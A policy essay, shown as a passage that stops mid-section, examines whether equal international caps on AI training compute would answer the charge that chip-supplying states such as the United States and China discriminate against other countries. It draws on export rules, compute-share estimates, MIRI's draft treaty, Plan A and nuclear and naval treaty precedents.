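# Would compute caps that bind the supplier states answer the charge of discrimination?

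## Supplier states, compute caps and the charge of discrimination

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power, or compute, that a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Several governments already attach extra duties to models whose training passes a set amount of compute. A cap would forbid training above the limit. Most people who propose one want to stop, or at least delay, AI systems too capable for anyone to control. They propose limiting compute because a government can measure it. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but the chips that run it are physical and expensive, and they come from very few places.

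A supplier state is one that can grant or refuse others access to advanced AI chips, or to the machines and parts needed to make them. There are only a few, and two of them, the United States and China, are also home to the leading AI developers. If they limit other countries' training while their own firms carry on, they invite the charge of discrimination, a complaint familiar from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, that the powerful are held to a different rule from everyone else. The obvious reply is an equal cap, with the same limit and inspection rules for every party, including suppliers. Whether this reply works depends on what exactly the charge is, and the charge rests on some facts about chips.

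### Why training takes so many chips

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a real run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the training would take one H100 about 10¹⁰ seconds, or three centuries, and would take four thousand of them a month.

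The largest projects use far more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that a frontier project uses tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, that the H100 launched at $34,000, and that each chip draws around 1,000 watts. A hundred thousand such chips draw about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. A developer can't easily hide a facility like that, and can't fill it without a supplier's consent.

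### Where the chips come from

Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a fabrication plant, nearly always one owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Memory makers also ship high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, to TSMC, which packages it with the processor. A single Dutch company builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the fabrication plants need to etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon.

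| Stage | Main firms | Home state |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States |
| Design | Huawei | China |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron | United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands |

Fabrication, memory and lithography are chokepoints because so few firms or states control each one that they can block everyone else. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can require a licence for a chip made abroad with American technology, so a sale from Taiwan to a third country may need Washington's permission. The other supplier states have their own controls, which do not always match the American ones. Bills now before the US Senate would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match them, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration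 moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

China is a poor fit for the label "supplier state". At present it is a leading AI developer and the main target of other countries' restrictions, but only a minor supplier. Huawei designs its own chips and built up a manufacturing chain after US controls restricted its access to TSMC. However, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

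### Who holds the compute

In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries together, and they probably own less than that. By a separate Epoch AI count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, and they run data centres abroad, so part of the 18 per cent belongs to them.

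The Chinese figure is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip). The median, 660,000, would be about a third of everything China has, which implies a Chinese total near 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 12 per cent, close to the customs estimate. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts the American advantage at between 9 and 12 to 1, somewhat larger than the 7 to 1 or so that the customs shares imply. I would not rely on any exact ratio, but no estimate here puts the two countries near parity.

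As of August 2026, the United States and China accounted for almost all the estimated training compute in a chart that the writer Dror Poleg built from Epoch's database of notable models. The database covers selected models, so the chart describes only training at the frontier.

A state that stockpiled chips now could not hold out for long if suppliers later refused to sell to it. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that steady rate, roughly half of all the AI compute ever sold is less than nine months old. The median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is only 3.9 years. A country that lost access to new chips would therefore be unable to compete at the frontier within a few years, even with its old ones, so whoever controls the supply of chips in effect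 controls who can train frontier models.

### The export rules in late 2026

The United States has had broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Two rules from 2026 set most of the current terms.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 to China, but kept the presumption for stronger chips. To get a licence under the new policy, the exporter has to certify, among other things, that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.

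The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will remotely supply significant compute to companies based in China or in other states under a US arms embargo. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance" (speed weighted by precision), which works out at about 760 H100s.

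The November rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It exempts companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that someone files the required reports. If a Malaysian firm and an American firm built identical data centres in Malaysia, only the Malaysian firm's chips would need a licence under this provision. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a tiered worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

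These are limits on access to chips, not compute caps, though the agency says it issued the November rule partly to hinder the training of advanced models.

### The charge as an argument

Set out in steps, the discrimination charge runs as follows.

1. Supplier states restrict other states' access to the means of training advanced AI.
2. The same supplier states host the leading AI developers.
3. They accept no like limit on those developers.
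4. So the regime protects their lead as well as anyone's safety.

The export rules establish the restriction, at least for the United States, and the figures on training compute establish where the developers are. The absence of a similar limit is harder to establish, because the US and Chinese governments have been talking. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* covers an agreement of September 2026. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the US Treasury Secretary's later statement that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The channel and the promise about military decisions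 are worth having, but neither is a ceiling on training, and "minimum guardrails" is too vague to count as one. The premise therefore still holds, though a little less securely than a year ago.

Officials have stated that the current American controls are meant to preserve a lead, so there is no need to guess whether these lopsided rules do so only by accident, as a side effect of something done for good reasons. The January rule cites the "need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and the agency meant its conditions to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, spoke of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants Washington to approve exports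 only while American AI compute is at least ten times China's.

A future cap would not necessarily have the same purpose as the November rule, which is about rivals' misuse of the technology for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. If a cap is meant to prevent such misuse, treating rivals differently from oneself follows from the aim, and the charge of discrimination becomes a dispute over whom to trust. If it is meant to prevent a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control, the nationality of the laboratory makes no difference to the risk, and a state that caps others while exempting its own firms weakens its own case. The charge is therefore strongest against the kind of cap that safety advocates propose, unless the cap also binds the supplier states.

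A joint American and Chinese cap would also change who is complaining of discrimination. China now has as good a claim to that complaint as any state. If it helped write the cap, it would join the privileged side, and the complaint would be left to the states that share the remaining 18 per cent or so of compute.

### The nuclear precedent

The comparison comes from the NPT's division of its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. As Carl Robichaud recounts in Asterisk, the members that had tested weapons agreed not to share the technology, and the others agreed not to acquire weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material does not go into bombs. Article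 VI adds a duty to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but sets no timeline. The treaty has 191 signatories, so nearly every country has accepted the lesser status. India has never signed, and has objected to the treaty as discriminatory since the 1960s.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel" and doubts that chips could support another one, since smugglers move them, Chinese firms may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Besides these doubts about feasibility, the article draws two contrasts that bear on fairness. A state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, whereas computing power gives advantage by degrees, so there is no natural line at which to divide states into classes. AI is also a general-purpose technology. A government that gives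 up the bomb can still generate electricity and treat patients, but one that is short of compute may lose ground in medicine and industry as well as weapons. For that reason, the discrimination charge should weigh more heavily against limits on compute than it did against the NPT. A cap on training alone would weaken the charge somewhat, because countries could still use existing models.

### What an equal cap would and would not touch

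The four-step argument depends on the premise that suppliers accept no similar limit, so it fails under an equal cap. But a government in Jakarta or Brasília could accept this and still feel cheated, because "discrimination" covers several different complaints.

One question is whether the rule holds an American company and an Indonesian one to the same number of FLOP. An equal cap does so by definition, and on paper it also gives both the same duty to admit inspectors. But that duty doesn't guarantee that inspectors will get inside the buildings they need to see, most of which belong to a few American companies.

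A treaty could set the same compute limit for every state but let each one exclude its military computing. The terms would be equal, but the exemption would benefit states with large military programmes. Whether an equal cap answers this complaint therefore depends on whether the treaty includes such an exemption.

The cap's terms do not address other complaints. One is about starting positions, since a limit on new training runs would not affect the 72 per cent of compute already in the United States or the models its companies have already trained. Another is about who decides, since somebody has to choose the limit and then lower it as better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same training thresholds for all, but the initial members of its executive council are the United States and China.

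In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the penalties it may impose on countries that tolerate evasion: import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower standing in the export-control system. Brazil and Malaysia, both newly subject to licensing under that rule, could not retaliate by withholding leading AI chips from the United States, because they fabricate none.

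## The case that equal caps answer the charge

More than fifty years after the NPT came into force, its five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons. On one view, this accounts for nearly all the resentment of the treaty, because most governments can accept a ban on the bomb but resent one with five exceptions. If that is right, the remedy for compute is simply for the United States and China to accept the limit on the same day as everyone else, so that no state keeps what the others give up.

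The Chemical Weapons Convention lends some support to the view that equal caps would answer the charge. It puts the same ban on all 193 parties, including the United States and Russia, which owned the largest stockpiles. Governments have accused one another of cheating and of destroying their stocks too slowly, but the treaty exempts no class of states from the ban.

An AI treaty could also come earlier in the technology's development. Five states had already tested a bomb when governments negotiated the NPT. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, so a ban on it would not need to exempt anyone. Scher and colleagues draw the same contrast between the NPT, which contains an existing threat, and their draft agreement of November 2025, which is meant to prevent one. Their precedent is the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons,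 which forbids every party to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have written the most detailed draft treaty for an equal cap. They think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They want governments to halt progress towards it, perhaps for decades, but acknowledge that the political will is missing.

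### Two first articles

The first two articles of the NPT divide its parties into two classes. In Article I, each of the five nuclear-weapon states "undertakes not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever nuclear weapons" and promises not to help other states make them. This requires the five to give up nothing they already have. Article II puts a heavier duty on all other parties, which must never acquire such weapons.

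MIRI's *Summary*, an abridged guide to the draft, traces the draft's Article I to Article I of the NPT. The NPT sets different obligations for nuclear and non-nuclear states, but the draft's article applies the same ones to "Each Party". Each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence, prevents anyone within its borders from doing so, and avoids work that would materially advance towards it. This is broader than the nuclear powers' promise under the NPT's Article I not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think that refraining from helping others would not be enough, because a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal.

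Article I of the draft still distinguishes between parties and non-parties. Only parties may own or run AI chips and chip factories that could, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence. But any government can become a party by signing, whereas Brazil could never become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, whatever it signed. A defender of equal caps can fairly call this a condition of membership, though a government that would rather stay out will call it compulsion, especially since the draft provides for sanctions.

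The draft also removes one opportunity for favouritism. A plant that enriches uranium can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so other governments have to decide whose intentions they believe. Under the draft's definitions, any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, regardless of who does it or why. Inspectors may disagree about how many FLOP a training run used, but that is a narrower dispute than one about motives.

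### The limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by size. A developer may do anything below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone.

For training runs from 10²² up to 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run before it starts and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be present at the site, and both must approve in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During training, the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

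The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the technical body may allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Low-precision operations count in full, so a developer can't stay under the limit by reducing precision.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which normally means further training of a model after its main run. The draft extends the term to any training on a model that is older than the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have released many of them for anyone to download, so a treaty could not recall those, but it could still stop people from modifying them heavily.

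This second limit matters a good deal for fairness. If the draft had only the 10²⁴ limit, an American company could add another 10²⁴ FLOP to a model it had already trained with hundreds of times that amount, while a newcomer in Brazil would have to start from nothing with the same allowance. The lower limit lets the American company keep its old model but removes most of the head start that model would give it.

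The approval rule would let a Chinese official in a Texas data centre refuse an American company permission for a run a hundredth the size of the smallest forbidden one. It's hard to imagine a supplier state accepting more intrusion than that, and the rule binds the two rivals equally. Brazil, however, would face the same limit without the same power of approval. A laboratory in São Paulo would need the consent of two foreign officials, and no Brazilian would have any say over the run in Texas.

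Negotiators could remove that flaw without changing the limits on training by adopting the procedure in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That draft has the same FLOP limits but requires reports to go to an international agency. If the agency has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days, the developer may go ahead.

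### What sixteen chips can do

Inspectors can enforce a limit on FLOP only if they know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would give each party 120 days to find every cluster bigger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it under monitoring at a declared site. A "cluster" covers chips that sit in one place, chips that work on a task together, and chips joined by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, so nobody could avoid monitoring by spreading one cluster over several rooms. Companies would still own their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely.

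Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Unlike the ban on large runs, this rule would therefore apply to institutions in countries that have never trained a frontier model.

The figure of 16 comes from arithmetic. If each chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a real run gets 40 per cent of that, then:

- 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second
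- 10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or 18 days
- 10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years. They assume the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones, and reaches 50 per cent of the chip's peak speed. Assuming 8-bit numbers is safer, since a cheat would choose the faster format. The table also includes the post-training limit and, for comparison, a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

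| Size of run | What begins there | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% of peak | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% of peak | 100,000 H100s, 16-bit, 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Reporting and approval | 18 days | 7 days | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 6 months | 10 weeks | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years | 7 hours |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could pass the reporting threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the main ban. The post-training limit is less secure, because a small laboratory with the same 16 chips and an openly released model could break it in ten weeks to six months. This is a weakness in the draft's enforcement more than in its fairness, since laboratories everywhere would have the same opportunity.

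### Who gives up most

A company with 100,000 H100s could complete the largest legal training run in seven hours. Clusters of that size belong to the leading developers, nearly all of them American or Chinese.

The draft's main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is lower than the compute developers had already used to train models when the draft came out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B used about 5 × 10²⁴. By MIRI's count, roughly 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Epoch AI put the largest runs of that year at around 5 × 10²⁶, five hundred times the limit. These counts are a year old and can only have risen since.

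On its first day, the cap would stop American and Chinese companies from doing something they do now. It would also bind companies in Indonesia or Brazil, but few of them have begun doing it. The NPT, by contrast, let the nuclear powers keep their weapons and barred other states from acquiring them. Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their agreement that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

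Leading powers have accepted limits below their existing strength before. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues do not discuss that treaty's ratio, which allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or America. The two leading navies gave up a great many ships, but Japanese governments still resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. As the case for equal caps would predict, large cuts by the strongest powers did not make up for unequal limits.

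An obvious objection is that 10²⁴ FLOP is far too low, since models trained with five hundred times as much have not caused a catastrophe. The draft's reply is that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and that better algorithms keep lowering it. It cites an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, in a little under six years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match what takes 5 × 10²⁶ now.

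Fairness is also a reason for a lower cap, because an equal cap shows that the suppliers are making a sacrifice only if it is below the size of the runs they already do. A cap at 10²⁷ FLOP would set the same limit for every state, but it would have stopped none of the runs of 2025. The suppliers would have given up nothing at first, while everyone would have faced the cap's inspections and chip controls.

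A low cap does hurt states that had hoped to catch up. A government planning a national model of DeepSeek-V3's size would have to abandon it, while the Americans and Chinese could keep using the models they already have.

### Research and the supply of chips

A developer with better algorithms can train a more capable model with the same number of FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a company two years ahead of its rivals gets nine times as much from 10²⁴ FLOP as they do. The leading companies are in the supplier states, so a cap on training alone would bind them less than it seems to, because they could keep extending their lead through research.

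Scher and colleagues would restrict research for a related reason. Without the restriction, progress towards superintelligence would continue under the cap. It would cover better methods of training general-purpose systems, methods for spreading a training run over many scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. An office of the technical body would decide which of this work may continue under supervision and which must stop. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

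The authors concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think it unavoidable here because a single discovery can have such a large effect. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years' progress at the usual rate.

Most of this burden would fall on the leaders too. The authors estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted topics and place auditors in some organisations. The ban on better chips would prevent Nvidia and TSMC from selling the next generation, their main product. It could also stop a Chinese or Indian chipmaker from closing the gap if the technical body treated catching up as an advance.

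The rules on trade may matter as much to third countries as the cap itself. Sales of AI chips between parties would have a presumption of approval, and the technical body would track each shipment. This would be a real improvement for Malaysia, whose companies now need an American licence to buy advanced chips, because it could buy chips and run existing models on them if it accepted monitoring. But any transfer of the machines that make chips would need the agreement of every member of the executive council, at first just the United States and China, so the existing chokepoints would remain.

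### Who goes first

The case for equal caps depends on the suppliers accepting the limit from the first day. Scher and colleagues don't expect to get there in one step, and sketch a hypothetical six-stage path that starts with the two leading powers.

1. The United States and China declare jointly that they will avoid certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
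2. They open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other confidentially each year about their most consequential systems and the data centres that run them, and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test the inspections on each other, while more countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement comes into force, with the limits on training.
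5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They put the solutions into practice and build it.

One advantage of this order is that American and Chinese laboratories would have foreign inspectors before anyone asked Brazil to admit them. Under the NPT, by contrast, the non-nuclear states accepted their ban at once and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate later. The AI safety channel that the two presidents agreed on in September 2026 looks like part of the second stage, and the "minimum guardrails" of November might turn out to be part of the first.

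Among the measures that governments could take at once, the same authors recommend keeping the development and supply of advanced AI chips within "a small group of countries" and working together to keep chips away from "groups of concern". Until the fourth stage, then, the suppliers would go on restricting other states' chips with no ceiling on their own training, and every step of the discrimination charge would still hold. If the third stage took ten years, the grievance would last through those years too. A promise to accept a cap later would repeat the undated promise of disarmament in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Negotiators could deal with this by tying each new export restriction to a dated limit on the suppliers' own training runs, but the staged plan doesn't do this.

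### Caps before MIRI's

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed an equal cap a few years before MIRI's draft, in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its main provision would ban every signatory from developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute, though it leaves enforcement to further negotiation. The ban would bind American companies exactly as it bound others. But because it limits only the compute used for new systems, the suppliers would keep their chips, the models they had already trained and their lead in algorithms. MIRI's limits on post-training and research narrow the advantages in existing models and algorithms.

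*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a milder, conditional treaty. A developer that wants to exceed its compute threshold must submit to audits of its model, information security and governance, overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes that can pause the work if they judge the risk unacceptable. The audits and the possibility of a pause bind the suppliers too, but they may train at any scale as long as they pass.

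The leaders would give up less under the conditional treaty, so they would presumably be more likely to sign it. But it is a weaker answer to the charge of discrimination, because nearly all the developers big enough to need the audits are in the supplier states, and in years when the audits went well the treaty would in effect license them to carry on. It also depends heavily on the auditors. If an institute passed a model in California and stopped one in Beijing, the Chinese government would want an explanation, and counting FLOP would not settle the dispute.

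### Plan A: pause, then share the research

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. The nonprofit, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a gloomy scenario of an uncontrolled race. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's aims, so the plan is at least meant to address something close to the discrimination charge.

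It begins with a stricter rule than MIRI's. The United States and China declare their computing infrastructure, and then the whole world stops training new models and uses its chips only to run existing ones. While the pause lasts, the cap on training compute is effectively zero for everyone.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, describes how training resumes after long negotiations. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train the new models in data centres that both governments can audit. A ceiling limits the models' capabilities, and the two countries raise it at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the most gifted humans, and spend about a decade using those systems to learn how to make more powerful ones safe.

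Once training resumes, the scenario no longer caps compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that the world's total compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while software progress is on hold from about 2030. "We’re not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The suppliers accept foreign auditors and the ceiling on capability, and they give up most of their secrets.

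This last part of the plan is called total research transparency. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained that data centres that train frontier models would publish their model architectures, training methods and safety techniques, while those that serve customers would stay private. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, adds that companies would make all their training code and algorithms public but keep the finished models and some of the data secure. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay in favour of the idea, the two governments would also use this openness to settle what their rules should contain. Each would see what the other's laboratories were doing and object to what it disliked, and the two might then agree to a ban.

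Plan A does more than any of the other designs to help latecomers overcome the leaders' advantage in algorithms. MIRI's draft would freeze that advantage, whereas Plan A would give much of it away. The co-author expects that newcomers could then turn money into chips and chips into frontier models, until AI resembled the car or telecoms industry, with providers in many countries. He expects companies to resist, and says they might have a legal claim to compensation for their intellectual property. But a start-up in Jakarta with the published code would still need chips, and under the plan the factories may ship only to customers that hold a licence.

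Openness also makes cheating easier. The co-author estimates that a secret project could use about 38 per cent of all progress under total transparency, compared with 7 per cent if outside researchers and auditors worked in long-term isolation. But under isolation, the public and most governments would receive almost none of the information needed to judge whether the systems were safe. They would have to trust the suppliers' assurances, and states that already suspect the suppliers of protecting a lead are unlikely to do that.

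Under Plan A, the suppliers would keep much of what they have. Their companies would continue to train and sell models. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its newer data centres and fall back on a reserve of chips. The co-author suggests sizing the reserves to reflect the balance of power before the deal, so the stored chips would preserve the American lead in hardware.

The plan also has little on how the two governments would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness about how companies train their models, but objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's compute without including any decision procedures. It is unclear what would happen if Beijing wanted to raise the ceiling and Washington did not.

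In Astral Codex Ten's account, every other country joins later as an observer with something short of a vote. These countries follow the rules, and in return they get data centres on their territory, a share of the wealth and access to the AI systems. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" but not strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. Non-nuclear states accepted rather similar terms in 1968, when the NPT offered them the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology in return for following a rule that others had largely written.

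## The case that equal caps preserve unequal positions

India rejected the 1968 NPT, and in May 1998 it tested five nuclear devices. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in a Foreign Affairs article, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Much of his complaint was about the treaty's unequal rules, which became permanent when it was extended indefinitely in 1995. He also asked why deterrence would not work for India if it worked for the West.

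By then, though, India had also rejected a treaty with equal rules. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every party to carry out any nuclear explosion. Before it opened for signature, the five nuclear powers had set off about two thousand test explosions, and India had set off one. With data from that many tests, weapon designers can maintain their warheads, and perhaps improve them, by computer simulation. Little of this is possible with data from a single test. India's negotiator called the agreement an "unequal treaty" and refused to sign, "not now, nor later".

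A compute cap is more like the test ban than the NPT. It limits a developer's future training runs but lets the developer keep everything it gained from earlier ones, so a cap that is the same for everyone can favour whoever is ahead when it starts.

India had other motives too, including China's arsenal and Pakistan's programme. After its tests in 1998 it announced a moratorium on further testing, so it apparently objected less to the restriction once it had a nuclear capability to preserve.

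### What a cap on new training leaves alone

Under MIRI's draft treaty, new models could be trained with up to 10²⁴ FLOP, while American companies could keep using old ones trained with five hundred times as much. Better algorithms would normally narrow this gap, but the draft also restricts research on them, so the gap could last as long as the treaty. The draft does not control the use of old models, because that would require far more invasive monitoring. Other countries would have no right to use these models without their owners' consent.

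Openly released models make this advantage smaller than the FLOP figures suggest. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes a JPMorgan analysis that puts two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, close to the American frontier. Anyone can download them, so if a cap took effect tomorrow, a ministry in Brasília could still run a nearly first-rate model and adapt it within the limit on post-training.

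Unpublished methods are harder to share out. The treaty's technical body would give the United States and China everything it learned from developers' training code, unfiltered, for their own checks. Brazil would have no right to see American or Chinese code.

Much of this knowledge is in people's heads. Scher and colleagues think the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. The draft forbids anyone to teach or publish prohibited research, which makes sense if the aim is to stop progress. But the ban could also prevent those people from telling a newcomer what their laboratories had discovered and kept secret.

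Stocks of chips would matter even if nobody trained new models, since a country needs chips to run the models it has. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that a state with 10,000 times less compute than its rival can run 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model. Judging by the customs shares, the actual American advantage over China is about seven to one. With identical models and an equal cap, the United States could still run about seven copies for every one China ran.

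The present suppliers would keep control of chip supply, and under the draft they would use it chiefly against non-parties. Sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-parties would face a presumption of denial. Parties would need authorisation to sell non-parties even ordinary chips made on a 28-nanometre process or better, including the processors in modern phones and laptops.

A state can escape these controls by signing, but withdrawing later is hard. A party that withdraws must give a year's notice and, in that time, disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment or send them out of the country. So a government can't sign to get chips and then leave with them.

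### The battleship ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 contained both an equal cap and an unequal one. No party could build a battleship of more than 35,000 tons, but the limit on each battle fleet's total tonnage was 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. American negotiators derived this ratio from the ships that each navy had or was building in 1921, so the treaty wrote the navies' relative strength at that time into law.

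Japan had asked for 70 per cent of American strength and got 60. The difference mattered because Japanese planners reckoned that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. Against a Japanese fleet at 70 per cent, the Americans would have had 10 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.43 times Japan's strength, slightly too little. At 60 per cent they had 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67 times, which was enough.

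A cap on training works like the Washington Naval Treaty's 35,000-ton limit on individual battleships. It limits the size of each training run but, unlike the treaty, sets no limit on each state's total, so the ratio of chips between states depends on how many each owns. At seven to one, China's position would be much worse than Japan's was at five to three.

In 1934 Japan proposed to replace the ratio with a "common upper limit", the same total tonnage for every navy. Britain and the United States refused. Both had more than one ocean to guard, and with equal fleets Japan would have been the strongest power in the western Pacific. They rejected an equal cap for much the same reason that India later rejected the test ban, which was that an equal rule would have unequal effects. Japan gave notice of withdrawal that December, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

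The story also gives defenders of caps some support. Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation in Washington, accepted 60 per cent because he thought Japan would fall further behind in an open race. Japan's navy was already taking nearly a third of the state budget. He turned out to be right, since in 1940 Congress authorised expanding the US Navy by about 70 per cent in a single act. A trailing state can find a rule that holds it in second place intolerable even when it would be worse off without the rule.

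### Who decides

Japan at least took part in the conference that set its ratio. In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council controls the rules, and it starts with only the United States and China as members and acts by consensus. The Council appoints and can dismiss the head of the technical body. Either member can veto that body's decisions, including changes to the FLOP limits and exemptions from them.

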